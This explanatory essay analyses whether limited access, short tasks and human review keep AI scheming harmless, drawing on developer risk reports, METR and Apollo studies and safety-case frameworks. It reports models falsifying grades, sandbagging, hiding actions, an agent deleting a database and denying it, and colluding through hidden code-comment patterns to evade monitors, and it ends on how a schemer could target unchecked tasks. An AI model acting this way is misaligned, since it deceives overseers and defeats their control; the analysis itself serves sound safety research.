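# Limited opportunity as a reason to expect little harm from AI scheming

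## Scheming and what an AI system needs to do serious harm

In AI safety research, an AI system is scheming when it pretends to be aligned (to have the aims its developers intended) while secretly pursuing another aim. Researchers worry mostly about large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text. These models write answers and computer code, and they increasingly carry out work on other computers by themselves. In controlled tests, models from several companies have behaved in ways that fit the definition of scheming. Some developers have replied that the danger in practice is small for now, because the models' tasks are short, their permissions are narrow, and people check their work, which leaves them few chances to do serious harm.

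The argument from limited opportunity concerns the circumstances in which people use a model, so it could hold even for a model that would scheme given the chance. Judging it requires a clear idea of what scheming is and what else must be in place before scheming causes harm.

### Scheming, mistakes and simple deception

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who wants to make as much money as possible. Breaking the law often earns more than following it, so a trader without integrity may break it and cover their tracks. To an outsider, a trader who does this well looks as lawful as an honest colleague, and more successful. Concealment also makes scheming harder to fix than most faults in a model, because when the bad behaviour disappears after training, the developer cannot tell from the outside whether the training removed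 the tendency or taught the model to hide it better.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, says that scheming becomes possible when a system has goals its developer did not intend, pursues them consistently across many situations, and has situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing enough about its own position, including whether someone is testing it, to act on that knowledge. One experiment shows why this awareness matters. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming on another evaluation, and told it that it would not be released if this was discovered. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because its reasoning had identified the situation as a test. In rare cases, its reasoning accepted the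 developers' claim that nobody could check its grading, and o3 deliberately gave a false grade.

Words like "goal" and "pretend" need care when applied to AI systems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use ideas from criminology to analyse AI misbehaviour, but they note that AI systems are not human actors and claim only a structural parallel. Here, a goal is an outcome towards which a system's actions keep tending, whether or not the system has an inner life.

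Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, call a mistake with no hidden aim behind it a pure malfunction. Their example is a rare string of letters that confused some early OpenAI models. A user who asked what the string meant got an explanation of the word "distribute".

Simple deception lies closer to scheming. The most common failure in OpenAI's account is a model that pretends to have completed a task, for instance by falsely claiming to have improved a user's code. Such deception serves only the task at hand. On an OpenAI test built from conversations typical of real use, training against scheming cut the rate of such deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, found the same pattern in models used inside AI companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks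 routinely took deceptive or overreaching steps to finish them or seem to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Published "scheming rates" tend to blur this distinction. OpenAI and Apollo Research counted covert actions rather than scheming itself. OpenAI defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", and they appeared in 13% of o3's tests before the training and 0.4% after. A model may take a covert action as part of a longer plan or only to hide a botched job, so the percentages show how often models concealed something but not why.

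Sabotage, a wider term than scheming, means harmful action that an AI system takes on its own inside an organisation, such as tampering with the organisation's computer systems or decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allows for three causes in its *Risk Report* (2026): a model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Limits on a model's access help against all three, because a model that cannot get into the payroll system cannot damage it, deliberately or by accident.

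### Agents and their affordances

An agent is an AI model set up to take actions as well as answer questions. Someone gives it an objective, and it works out steps, carries them out with software tools, reads the results and repeats this until it finishes or stops. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing such systems, lists the components of an agent as the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Access controls and monitoring surround these components.

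Suppose a programmer wants to fix a fault in a website. In a chat, the model suggests a change and the programmer reads it before deciding whether to use it, so the model can do harm only if the programmer acts on what it suggests. An agent can edit the website's code, run the tests and put the new version online itself. To do so it needs tools, and usually credentials, meaning the passwords or digital keys that let software into an account. It may run for hours without anyone reading each step. A company can also run many copies of the same model at once, which adds the risk that they work together. Huang and colleagues tested several simulated dangers, including one in which AI systems coordinate to get around constraints that none could easily overcome alone.

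AI companies already commonly worked this way by early 2026. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for research, model training, security and product safeguards, and in some settings it ran without a human operator.

Researchers call the things a deployment makes available to an AI system its affordances. The definition most often used in this field, from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), is "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system". These include tools, credentials, network access, running time and other agents that the system can call on. Sharkey and colleagues add that a system gains affordances when more people use it, when more outside systems connect to it, and when it stays connected to the world during training. Guardrails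 reduce a system's affordances.

Affordances determine how much of its underlying ability a model can use, without changing the ability itself. For example, a system able to browse the web still needs an internet connection to do so. Sharkey and colleagues also count affordances that a system could eventually make available to itself from its current situation. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but could open a web browser and find an online calculator. The list of tools a developer gives an agent may therefore understate what the agent can access.

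Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions, the actions it is authorised to take. An agent may have technical access to a social media site to read posts, but lack permission to publish any. If only a written instruction enforces that restriction, the agent can still publish. In a more consequential example from the same paper, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of access.

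### Means, motive and opportunity

A dishonest clerk at a trading company might want to steal and know enough bookkeeping to hide a false payment among the month's invoices. If he only sorts the post and has no login to the accounts, his skill and bad intentions do the company no harm. He becomes dangerous once he has the login and the right to approve payments. If a colleague must countersign each payment, the danger depends on how closely the colleague reads and whether somebody has left a password on a note beside the screen.

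An AI system needs means, motive and opportunity to do harm on purpose. Its means are the capabilities to carry out the harmful act and, if necessary, conceal it. Motive corresponds to what researchers call propensity, which is how likely a model is to attempt the act when it could. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability and propensity with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually refused to write harmful content but would produce it when users found a way around the refusal. Opportunity is the chance to attempt harm and succeed in a given deployment, and it depends on the model's affordances and the checks around it.

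Security services have long reasoned about human staff in this way. Guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on insider risk treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary for malign behaviour. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) assesses a safety argument about AI sabotage, the "RobotCorp case", against that guidance and calls a scheming AI "somewhat analogous to a human insider". The argument covered capability and opportunity but included little about motivation. It also left out harm that an AI system and a person cause together, knowingly or not. A clerk without a login can still get a payment made by persuading a colleague to make it. Stix and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems may one day persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

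The analogy fits less well when a company uses many copies of one model. A hundred clerks differ in character and most are honest, whereas a hundred copies of a model share the same training, so a bad tendency in one is likely to be present in all.

METR organised its 2026 assessment of AI companies' internal agents around much the same conditions. It asked what the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. Huang and colleagues turned a similar scheme into a number. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and skill at evading monitors, then multiplied the three scores:

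loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the score multiplies its factors, it is close to zero whenever any one of them is, however high the others are. The researchers then tested the models in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful objective and a monitoring program missed it when reading the record afterwards. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across models (1 would be a perfect match). Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to its skill at evading monitors.

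This moderately supports the idea that the conditions work jointly. The researchers built each test scenario from one element of each of the three factors, so some correlation was likely from the start. Their third factor, skill at evading a monitor, is not quite opportunity, because a model keeps that skill wherever it is deployed, while opportunity depends on the deployment. Every model in the study faced the same simulated settings, so the results cannot show how much protection a restricted setting gives.

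Anthropic's report comes closer to that question with two illustrative cases. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people always reviewed their work heavily, the company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely ran significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, it would consider such sabotage highly plausible, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Both conclusions are judgements rather than measurements. The first case also combines weak models with heavy review, so it does not show how safe a strong model under heavy review would be.

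### Who makes claims about safety, and which condition they deny

Most public statements about these risks come from the developers. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. A risk report makes a broader argument, with evidence, about how much danger the developer's models pose. Anthropic published a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. In February 2026 it published its first risk report under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling severe risks. The February report covers all of Anthropic's models, including any run only internally, and assesses the safeguards as well as the models. Anthropic expects to issue a new report every three to six months.

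Outside evaluators check some of this work. METR reviewed the pilot, and later METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended that readers rely on its review of the first version it received. These evaluators are only partly independent. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but according to its *Featured Research* page, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models. In the scheming study, Apollo Research led the evaluations, while OpenAI led most of the model training and granted limited access to the models' hidden reasoning.

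A reassuring statement in any of these documents may rest on a lack of opportunity, means or motive, so it helps to check which. OpenAI's 2025 remark that deployed models have "little opportunity" to scheme harmfully is about opportunity. Apollo Research, writing about the same tests on the same day, pointed to a lack of means when it said it did not think current models were capable of the most concerning forms of scheming. Anthropic's February 2026 report relies heavily on a lack of motive, since the company did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

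A claim that an AI system lacks the means to do serious harm may not hold for a stronger model, but testers can look for the new ability before release. Claims about motive are the hardest to check, because good conduct in a test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests. Apollo Research found that o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. During one OpenAI training run without safety training, the share of test samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

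An AI system's opportunity to do harm can change without any change to the model. For example, a customer can connect an agent to their company's payment system in an afternoon, and the model's system card will stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues recommended in 2023 that auditors examine any decision to expand a system's affordances, including decisions made during training.

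## How developers and evaluators stated the reassurance

### OpenAI's statement of September 2025

When OpenAI published its scheming research on 17 September 2025, it wrote that models in current deployments have "little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm". The researchers had built their tests to simulate situations they expected AI systems to face in future, so covert behaviour in those tests did not mean that models were causing harm in ordinary use.

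OpenAI wrote that most failures in practice were simple deceptions, which it had tried to reduce by training GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossible or badly specified. It also said it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming. But it expected the danger to grow as AI systems took on more complex tasks with real consequences and pursued longer-term goals, and it wrote that safeguards and testing would have to grow too.

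The remark about flipping a switch concerns propensity. Like most claims about motive, it can't rule out a model that hides its aims well, because such a model would also leave no evidence. A lack of opportunity would protect people even from that model.

But OpenAI reported no measurement of opportunity, and its test results cannot show how often a model has the chance to do damage in real work. Measuring that would require figures on how many agents can change important systems, how long they run unattended and how much of their work somebody checks.

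OpenAI also changes its wording, from models having "little opportunity" near the start of the post to models that "rarely have opportunities" in the conclusion. Having a little opportunity in every deployment differs from having ample opportunity in a few. If one task in a million gave a model a real chance to do damage, a hundred million tasks would contain about a hundred such chances.

OpenAI also did not define "significant harm". Two days after the post, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about a user who had spent about ten days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the live database and then denied it. The loss was costly, and Replit's chief executive apologised publicly. Hobbhahn called this deception rather than clear scheming, so the case does not contradict OpenAI's claim. Still, an agent in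 an ordinary customer deployment had enough access to destroy something valuable. OpenAI's claim is easier to accept if significant harm means a catastrophe than if it includes a customer losing their data.

### Anthropic's conditional form

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 called serious sabotage "very unlikely" for unreliable models under heavy review, and "highly plausible" for models working with as little oversight as senior staff.

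OpenAI asserted that current deployments were on the safe side. Claude Opus 4.6 fell somewhere between Anthropic's two cases. It was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and it sometimes worked without a human operator. Neither case is therefore enough to determine how dangerous the model was.

Anthropic gave other reasons for rating the risk "very low but not negligible." It doubted that the model had dangerous goals and argued that the model very probably could not have hidden such goals from the company's tests. It also argued that the model had limited ability to carry out long, complex plans or to reason without writing its reasoning where people could read it. Anthropic concluded that these limits, combined with monitoring and security controls, made ambitious harmful action very difficult.

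Anthropic expected better models to move its own operations towards the second case. It wrote that models roughly as capable as its research scientists would probably do significant technical work routinely with very little oversight. On this view, more capable models have more opportunity to do harm, presumably because a company sees less reason to check every step of a model that seldom fails.

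### What METR and Apollo Research argued from

METR's assessments in 2025 rested mainly on capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could sabotage further AI development, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or keep itself running independently of humans. The main evidence was the model's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a plausible range from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR judged this far short of what the dangers would require. METR's own summary also cites an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. METR did not rely on restrictions on the model's access to reach its conclusion.

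METR did point out, as the system card also reports, that these risks apply to a developer's internal use of a model and to theft of the model. If GPT-5 had been dangerous, the best time for precautions would therefore have passed before METR began testing. OpenAI's statement the following month referred to "production settings", which usually means products in public use, and left unclear whether the reassurance covered the company's internal use.

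Opportunity became more prominent in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had based its general case on means and motive, arguing that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because the model's capabilities were limited, but objected that Anthropic had not explained how complex sabotage would need to be to spoil safety research or corrupt the training data of future models. The argument from capability therefore depended partly on limited opportunity, because METR thought the answer probably depends on the company's precautions and that such sabotage might be within reach of current systems "if no precautions were taken at all".

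In its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR again relied on time horizons, but it also explicitly assumed that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI. OpenAI had assured METR that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR did not verify these assurances. "Some human oversight" could mean anything from approving every command to reading an occasional summary, so it is largely unclear how much opportunity remained. METR also left general sabotage inside AI companies out of the assessment, partly because a convincing answer might have required working much more closely with the developer.

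Apollo Research based its reassurance on models' capabilities and propensities. On the day of OpenAI's post, it reported that models often guessed wrongly what a test was for, that their covert acts were mostly reactions to the immediate situation, and that it had found no evidence of models actively pursuing longer-term hidden goals. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published in October, said that current models could not carry out coherent, long-term scheming plans. He worried about a future in which AI companies hand much of their alignment research to automated researchers. Neither statement cited restricted access as a reason for reassurance.

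Apollo Research's own evidence suggested that reassurance based on models being weak would not last. Its *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (June 2025) had found that more capable models schemed at higher rates and in more sophisticated ways, although results varied widely between tasks.

METR has since made opportunity more central to its work. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

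### The argument in four steps

No developer wrote the argument from limited opportunity out in full, but OpenAI's remarks imply something like this:

1. To do serious harm by scheming, an AI system needs access to something important, enough time to act, and freedom from checks that would stop it.
2. Today's deployments give AI systems little of these.
3. Serious harm from scheming is therefore unlikely today, whatever a system wants.
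4. This conclusion holds only while deployments stay this restricted.

Step 3 follows only if step 2 is true of every deployment in which serious harm could begin, not just the typical one. If a thousand companies use a model to draft letters and one gives it administrator rights over a power grid's computers, the letter-drafting deployments do not reduce the danger to the grid. Internal deployment at AI companies is an obvious place to look for exceptions, since models there may work on the training and safeguards of other models. Step 2 also combines claims about task length, permissions and human review, each of which needs its own evidence.

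Step 4 limits the reassurance to a particular period. OpenAI included this limit when it wrote that it expected the situation to change as AI systems took on more important and longer tasks. A statement about deployments in September 2025 therefore does not establish that the same is true a year later, and anyone who repeats it has to look at the deployments again.

### Strong and weak versions

A strong version of the argument is that limited opportunity is sufficient by itself, so even a skilled model with bad aims would do little serious harm because its deployment would give it no opportunity. In a weaker version, limited opportunity is one reason among several, and the case for low risk also depends on the model lacking certain skills or dangerous goals.

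Of these organisations, OpenAI came closest to the strong version. Its sentence about opportunity does not depend on a model's aims or abilities, and someone reading only that sentence could reasonably conclude that limited opportunity is enough reason to expect little harm. But OpenAI immediately went on to discuss the lack of evidence for harmful scheming, and it never claimed that existing restrictions would contain a determined schemer.

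Anthropic held the weak version. It based its reassurance on both the models' unreliability and heavy review, and its reports weigh several mitigating factors for each path to harm. METR's 2025 assessments also fit the weak version, and they rely mostly on the models' limited capability. Apollo Research held neither version because it did not argue from limited opportunity. According to the text introducing Wiblin's interview with Hobbhahn, scheming poses no significant risk now but could become dangerous as models grow more able and people give them more power to make decisions, a view closer to the weak version.

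The strong version doesn't require anyone to know what a model wants, but a single overlooked route to an important system is enough to defeat it. The weak version can survive the failure of one protection if the others hold, but it can be hard to tell which protections are essential. METR made this criticism of Anthropic's pilot report and asked the company to spell out which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they proved wrong.

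The weak version is also much less reassuring if the protections tend to fail together, as there is reason to expect. Anthropic had argued in its pilot that Claude Opus 4's unreliability greatly reduced how widely the company used it and what affordances it received. A more reliable successor would be less limited by incompetence and would also gain access.

Motive may change with the task. Hobbhahn expects that as developers train models on tasks lasting days or weeks, the models will learn that money, computing power and internet access help with almost any task. Those lessons could become preferences. The wording of a task can matter too. In one of Apollo's tests, which OpenAI described in the GPT-5 system card, the model was under pressure to falsify records. It took the covert action 3.4% of the time when its instructions gave it a mild goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and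 20.7% of the time when they called the goal its sole measure of success. The test was artificial, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, but the model's behavior depended heavily on its instructions. Estimating each protection separately and multiplying the results would therefore make the combined risk look too small.

### Harm spread over many small acts

The premise that serious harm needs access, time and freedom from checks fits a dramatic act, such as copying a model out of the company's computers, better than it fits harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic describes a model that subtly misrepresents results across many research tasks until the company places unwarranted trust in a safeguard, which the model later exploits. Each misrepresentation needs only the access a research assistant already has. The model reads some data and writes a summary, and a person who checks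 the summary may find nothing worse than an odd choice of emphasis.

Anthropic treats a similar danger as one of the main paths to harm. A model could sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability, by small amounts across safety research. METR added that an AI system could slow safety work by steering it, without spoiling any particular experiment. If researchers ask a model each week which of five experiments to run first, it has some influence over the whole programme even if it cannot touch the experiments.

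Many small acts bring many chances of discovery. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of noticing each one, the chance that 200 would all pass unnoticed would be about 13% (0.99^200). But a reviewer who notices a fault may not recognise it as sabotage. OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's in conversations representative of real use. Given those rates, a reviewer who catches a slanted summary has good reason to treat it as another ordinary failure.

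Small acts also add up to much only if they push in the same direction. Many copies of a model, each seeing only its own task, would have to act toward the same end without communicating. Shared training could give them a common tendency, but neither Anthropic nor Apollo Research found evidence of a deliberate one. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model might avoid noticeable misbehavior for many months, which would make good conduct weak evidence of alignment. It thought this very unlikely for models of that generation, because it would expect to have first seen less successful attempts.

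These arguments are about motive, and limits on access do little to strengthen them. An organisation that gives models a large share of its research can be exposed to slow sabotage even if every task is short, narrow and reviewed. Someone who uses a chatbot to write the occasional letter faces much less risk from it, because small distortions have no long chain of work to build on.

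## How a claim about opportunity differs from a claim about capability

Someone who uses a chatbot only to write letters has two protections against scheming. The model may lack the skill to plan and hide anything serious, and even if it has the skill, writing letters gives it little opportunity to do harm. The developer removes the first protection by training a stronger model, and the user removes the second by connecting the chatbot to her bank account.

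A capability claim is that harm is unlikely because the model is weak, and an opportunity claim is that harm is unlikely because the model's job is narrow. People easily confuse them because they share a conclusion, but they need different evidence and stop being true for different reasons.

### What each claim describes

A capability claim is about the model itself. According to a philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". This definition doesn't depend on where people use the system, so a model that can break into a company's network has that capability even while it is sorting recipes.

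Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) contrasts saying that Jian can hit a home run with saying that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. Jian keeps the general ability while asleep or without a bat, but hitting one on the next pitch takes a bat and a pitch worth swinging at. An opportunity claim is like the statement about the next pitch because it depends on the model's circumstances at the time. The parallel is loose, since an opportunity claim usually covers thousands of deployments over many months.

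Stix and colleagues call a model's capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors, and its deployment context, affordances and permissions "extrinsic" factors. They based their practical advice on the extrinsic factors because researchers still understand little about how the intrinsic ones contribute to a loss of control. Much of the appeal of an opportunity claim is that a company can, for example, refuse an agent the payroll password without first settling what the agent could do with it or would want to do.

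Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe how a developer could build such claims into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They split the risk into three probabilities:

chance of an unacceptable outcome = chance that the AI can scheme × chance that it will scheme if it can × chance that it causes the outcome if it schemes

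A developer can argue that the model cannot scheme ("scheming inability"), that it could not cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it ("harm inability"), or that safeguards would prevent the harm ("harm control"). Arguments about the model's aims only supplement these, because researchers did not agree on how to make them strong.

Scheming inability is usually a capability claim, and harm control is an opportunity claim. Harm inability can be either, because Balesni and colleagues allow it to hold in all settings or only in one. Their example is a model with superhuman persuasion skills that is used as a classifier, sorting items into categories with nowhere to write out its reasoning. If the model can only mark emails as spam, it cannot use those skills to persuade anyone. The harm inability claim would no longer hold if the company moved the same model to its customer service desk.

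| | Capability claim | Opportunity claim |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A model, wherever people use it | A set of deployments |
| How to test it | Evaluations that push the model to do its best | Records of access, running time and review |
| Who can make it false | The developer, with a new model, or anyone who finds a better way to use the old one | Anyone who changes the setting, including a customer or the model itself |
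| How fast it lapses | Usually over months, as stronger models arrive | Within minutes if someone grants access, or slowly as reviewers tire |
| Whether it covers outside customers | Mostly, since they use much the same model | Only if someone knows how they use it |

### Evidence for each claim

A capability is what a system could do if it tried, so evaluators testing a capability claim have to be confident that they have made the model try. They work out which skills a harmful act would need, write tasks that require those skills, run the model on them and combine the results. Balesni and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. The evaluators may overlook a skill, or their tasks may be too unlike real work. The model may also perform below its best, either because the evaluators prompted it badly or because it is sandbagging. One proposed remedy for sandbagging is to train the model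 on good answers to half of the tasks and test it on the other half, since a model that has just learned to answer well should find it hard to pretend that it can't.

An opportunity claim has to be checked against the records of the organisation that uses the model, such as logs of the systems its agents have contacted, because examining the model cannot settle it. Outside evaluators can test a public model's skills without the developer's help, but they can see these records only if the organisation shares them.

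Sometimes the records show that a model did have the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, separately assesses whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered. The company concluded that it could not "rely solely on limited affordances" to rule out any of them.

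### How each claim becomes out of date

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions, some of which concern a new model's skills. Anthropic would reconsider if a model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. It would also reconsider if a new model's reasoning improved as much as that of leading models did in three months of early 2025.

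Other items on the list concern the setting. Anthropic would reconsider if it deployed a new model where one of its paths to harm clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of what the model was doing. It would also reconsider if models came to do nearly all the important work in a critical area of safety research and no expert reviewed that work closely, which could happen without a new model. Another item, a major government coming to rely heavily on an AI system for high-stakes decisions, is largely outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic would have to learn of it before it could respond.

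A claim about one particular model's capabilities can stay fairly accurate over time, although people may find better ways to use the model. A claim about "current models" goes out of date when stronger ones appear. In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best publicly known agents could handle tasks that would take a person up to 30 minutes, and in some cases much longer ones. Nine months later, METR estimated more than two hours for GPT-5. The figures were measured differently, so the comparison is rough, but a reassurance based on the 2024 figure would have needed revision within a year.

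An opportunity claim can become false as soon as someone gives an agent a new password. It can also weaken without anyone deciding to change the agent's access. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers become less vigilant during long periods without incidents, and that a scheming system might learn how its checks work and adapt to them. A company can quickly restore the limit on access by withdrawing the password, whereas removing a skill from a trained model is usually much harder. However, Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to give AI systems broader access in higher-stakes settings.

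### Outside customers

Customers use much the same model as the developer's own staff, so a capability claim applies fairly well to customers' use too. The main exception is a customer who fine-tunes the model on their own examples. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person might train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could not have devised on its own.

A claim about a model's opportunities inside the company that developed it does not carry over to customers' use of the model. Anthropic wrote that it knew less about how other organisations used its models and had much less ability to monitor them. Its terms of service forbid customers to develop competing frontier models with Claude, but privacy limits how far it can enforce the rule.

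Some arguments about opportunity apply only to a developer's internal use of its model. Anthropic argued that if information that causes misaligned behaviour spread to hundreds of copies of Claude within a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepts this reasoning for Anthropic's internal use of the model but not for external use. METR also wanted Anthropic to treat its case as doubtful if another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, because weaker safeguards there might give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

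Anthropic excluded external use from its assessment of Mythos Preview because only a small group of customers had access. A general release would remove that reason without changing the model.

### Claims that mix skill and setting

People may give an agent only short tasks because it lacks the capability for longer ones or because they have chosen to limit its opportunity. A customer who has watched an agent lose its way after an hour will give it half-hour jobs. This limit comes from the model's weakness, so it will disappear when a better model arrives, even though nobody has decided to relax a safeguard. Another customer may cap every session at half an hour as a matter of policy, though the agent could work all day. That cap will survive an upgrade, at least until somebody finds it inconvenient and lifts it. The two customers' usage records will look the same until the better model arrives.

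Human review also depends on the model's skill, because reviewers can stop only what they recognise as harmful. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical safety case that uses invented figures. An agent at an AI company prepares training data for other models, including one that turns invoices into spreadsheets. Testers instruct the agent to corrupt the data so that the invoice model will send payments to an account the agent controls. Without safeguards, the agent succeeds about half the time.

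The company then adds a monitor, a weaker but trusted model that sends the most suspicious 0.5% of outputs to human reviewers. This monitor often misses subtle attacks, so the company replaces it with a copy of the agent's model. The copy is better at spotting attacks, but the testers get it to cooperate with the agent through patterns hidden in code comments. The company then adds detectors that read the agent's internal activity. The combined system misses 1% of attacks, and the reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of those it catches, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of those fail because of the agent's mistakes, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed.

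The agent's job and the reviewers stay the same throughout, but its opportunity depends heavily on how well it can hide. The last halving comes entirely from the agent's mistakes, so a more reliable agent could double the risk without any change in the safeguards. The 0.75% figure also rests on the assumption that the testers are better than the agent at evading the checks, and Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that.

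Anthropic relied on a similar combination for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that the model's limited capabilities mostly helped indirectly, for example by making the company confident that a simple monitoring measure would catch bad behaviour. But preliminary results from METR suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring competently even with its written reasoning turned off, and METR expected that Opus 4.6 could too. If so, the monitoring gave less protection than one would expect from its design.

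A skilled model may also be able to use its capability to gain access. Balesni and colleagues warn that developers will find it harder to argue from a lack of affordances as AI systems become more autonomous, because such systems could gain affordances that nobody meant to give them. A system could find a password in an old file or exploit a flaw in the software that confines it, and in 2026 agents did reach systems they had not been given access to. Anthropic expected to give Opus 4.6 no higher security permissions than a single employee has, unless the company added further safeguards. METR mostly agreed with this reasoning but thought Claude probably had far more places to look for a weakness than any one employee. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions.

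The same restriction may therefore be enough to limit one model but only briefly delay its successor. Stix and colleagues allow for this in their concept of a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them independently.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Opportunity can change the risk enormously even when a model's propensity stays the same. Suppose that an AI company estimates the danger from its agents over a year with this formula:

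expected harmful successes = tasks × share of tasks with powerful access × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

"Powerful access" here means enough access to do serious harm. The table compares an early year of cautious use with a later year of much wider use, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share with powerful access | 0.1% | 10% |
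| Tasks with powerful access | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of an attempt in each such task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected attempts | 0.1 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 5% |
| Expected harmful successes | 0.001 | 5 |

The expected number of harmful successes rises 5,000-fold even though the model's propensity to attempt harm stays the same, so a developer that measured only propensity would have reported no change. The increase comes entirely from having ten times as many tasks, a hundred times the share with powerful access and five times the success rate (10 × 100 × 5). The chance of at least one harmful success rises from about one in a thousand in the early year to over 99% in the later year.

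The largest factor is the company's decision about access. If it had kept powerful access at 0.1% of tasks while everything else changed, the expected number of harmful successes in the later year would have been 0.05. The success rate could have risen because checks weakened or because the model became more skilled, and the formula does not separate these causes.

### When a schemer chooses its moments

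The formula assumes that attempts are spread randomly across the tasks with powerful access. A scheming system would be more likely to wait for moments when it expected to succeed unnoticed, so attempts would be more common where success was more likely.

Suppose the 5% success rate in the later year is an average over very uneven conditions. In 50,000 of the million tasks with powerful access, nobody checks anything and every attempt works. In the other 950,000, every attempt fails. If the model makes 100 attempts at random, about five succeed. If it makes all 100 on unchecked tasks, they all succeed, and there are no failed attempts for anyone to notice. In the early year, 10 of the 1,000 tasks are unchecked, so choosing well raises the expected number of successes a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1. A low average success rate is therefore weak protection against a system that can find the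 unchecked tasks.

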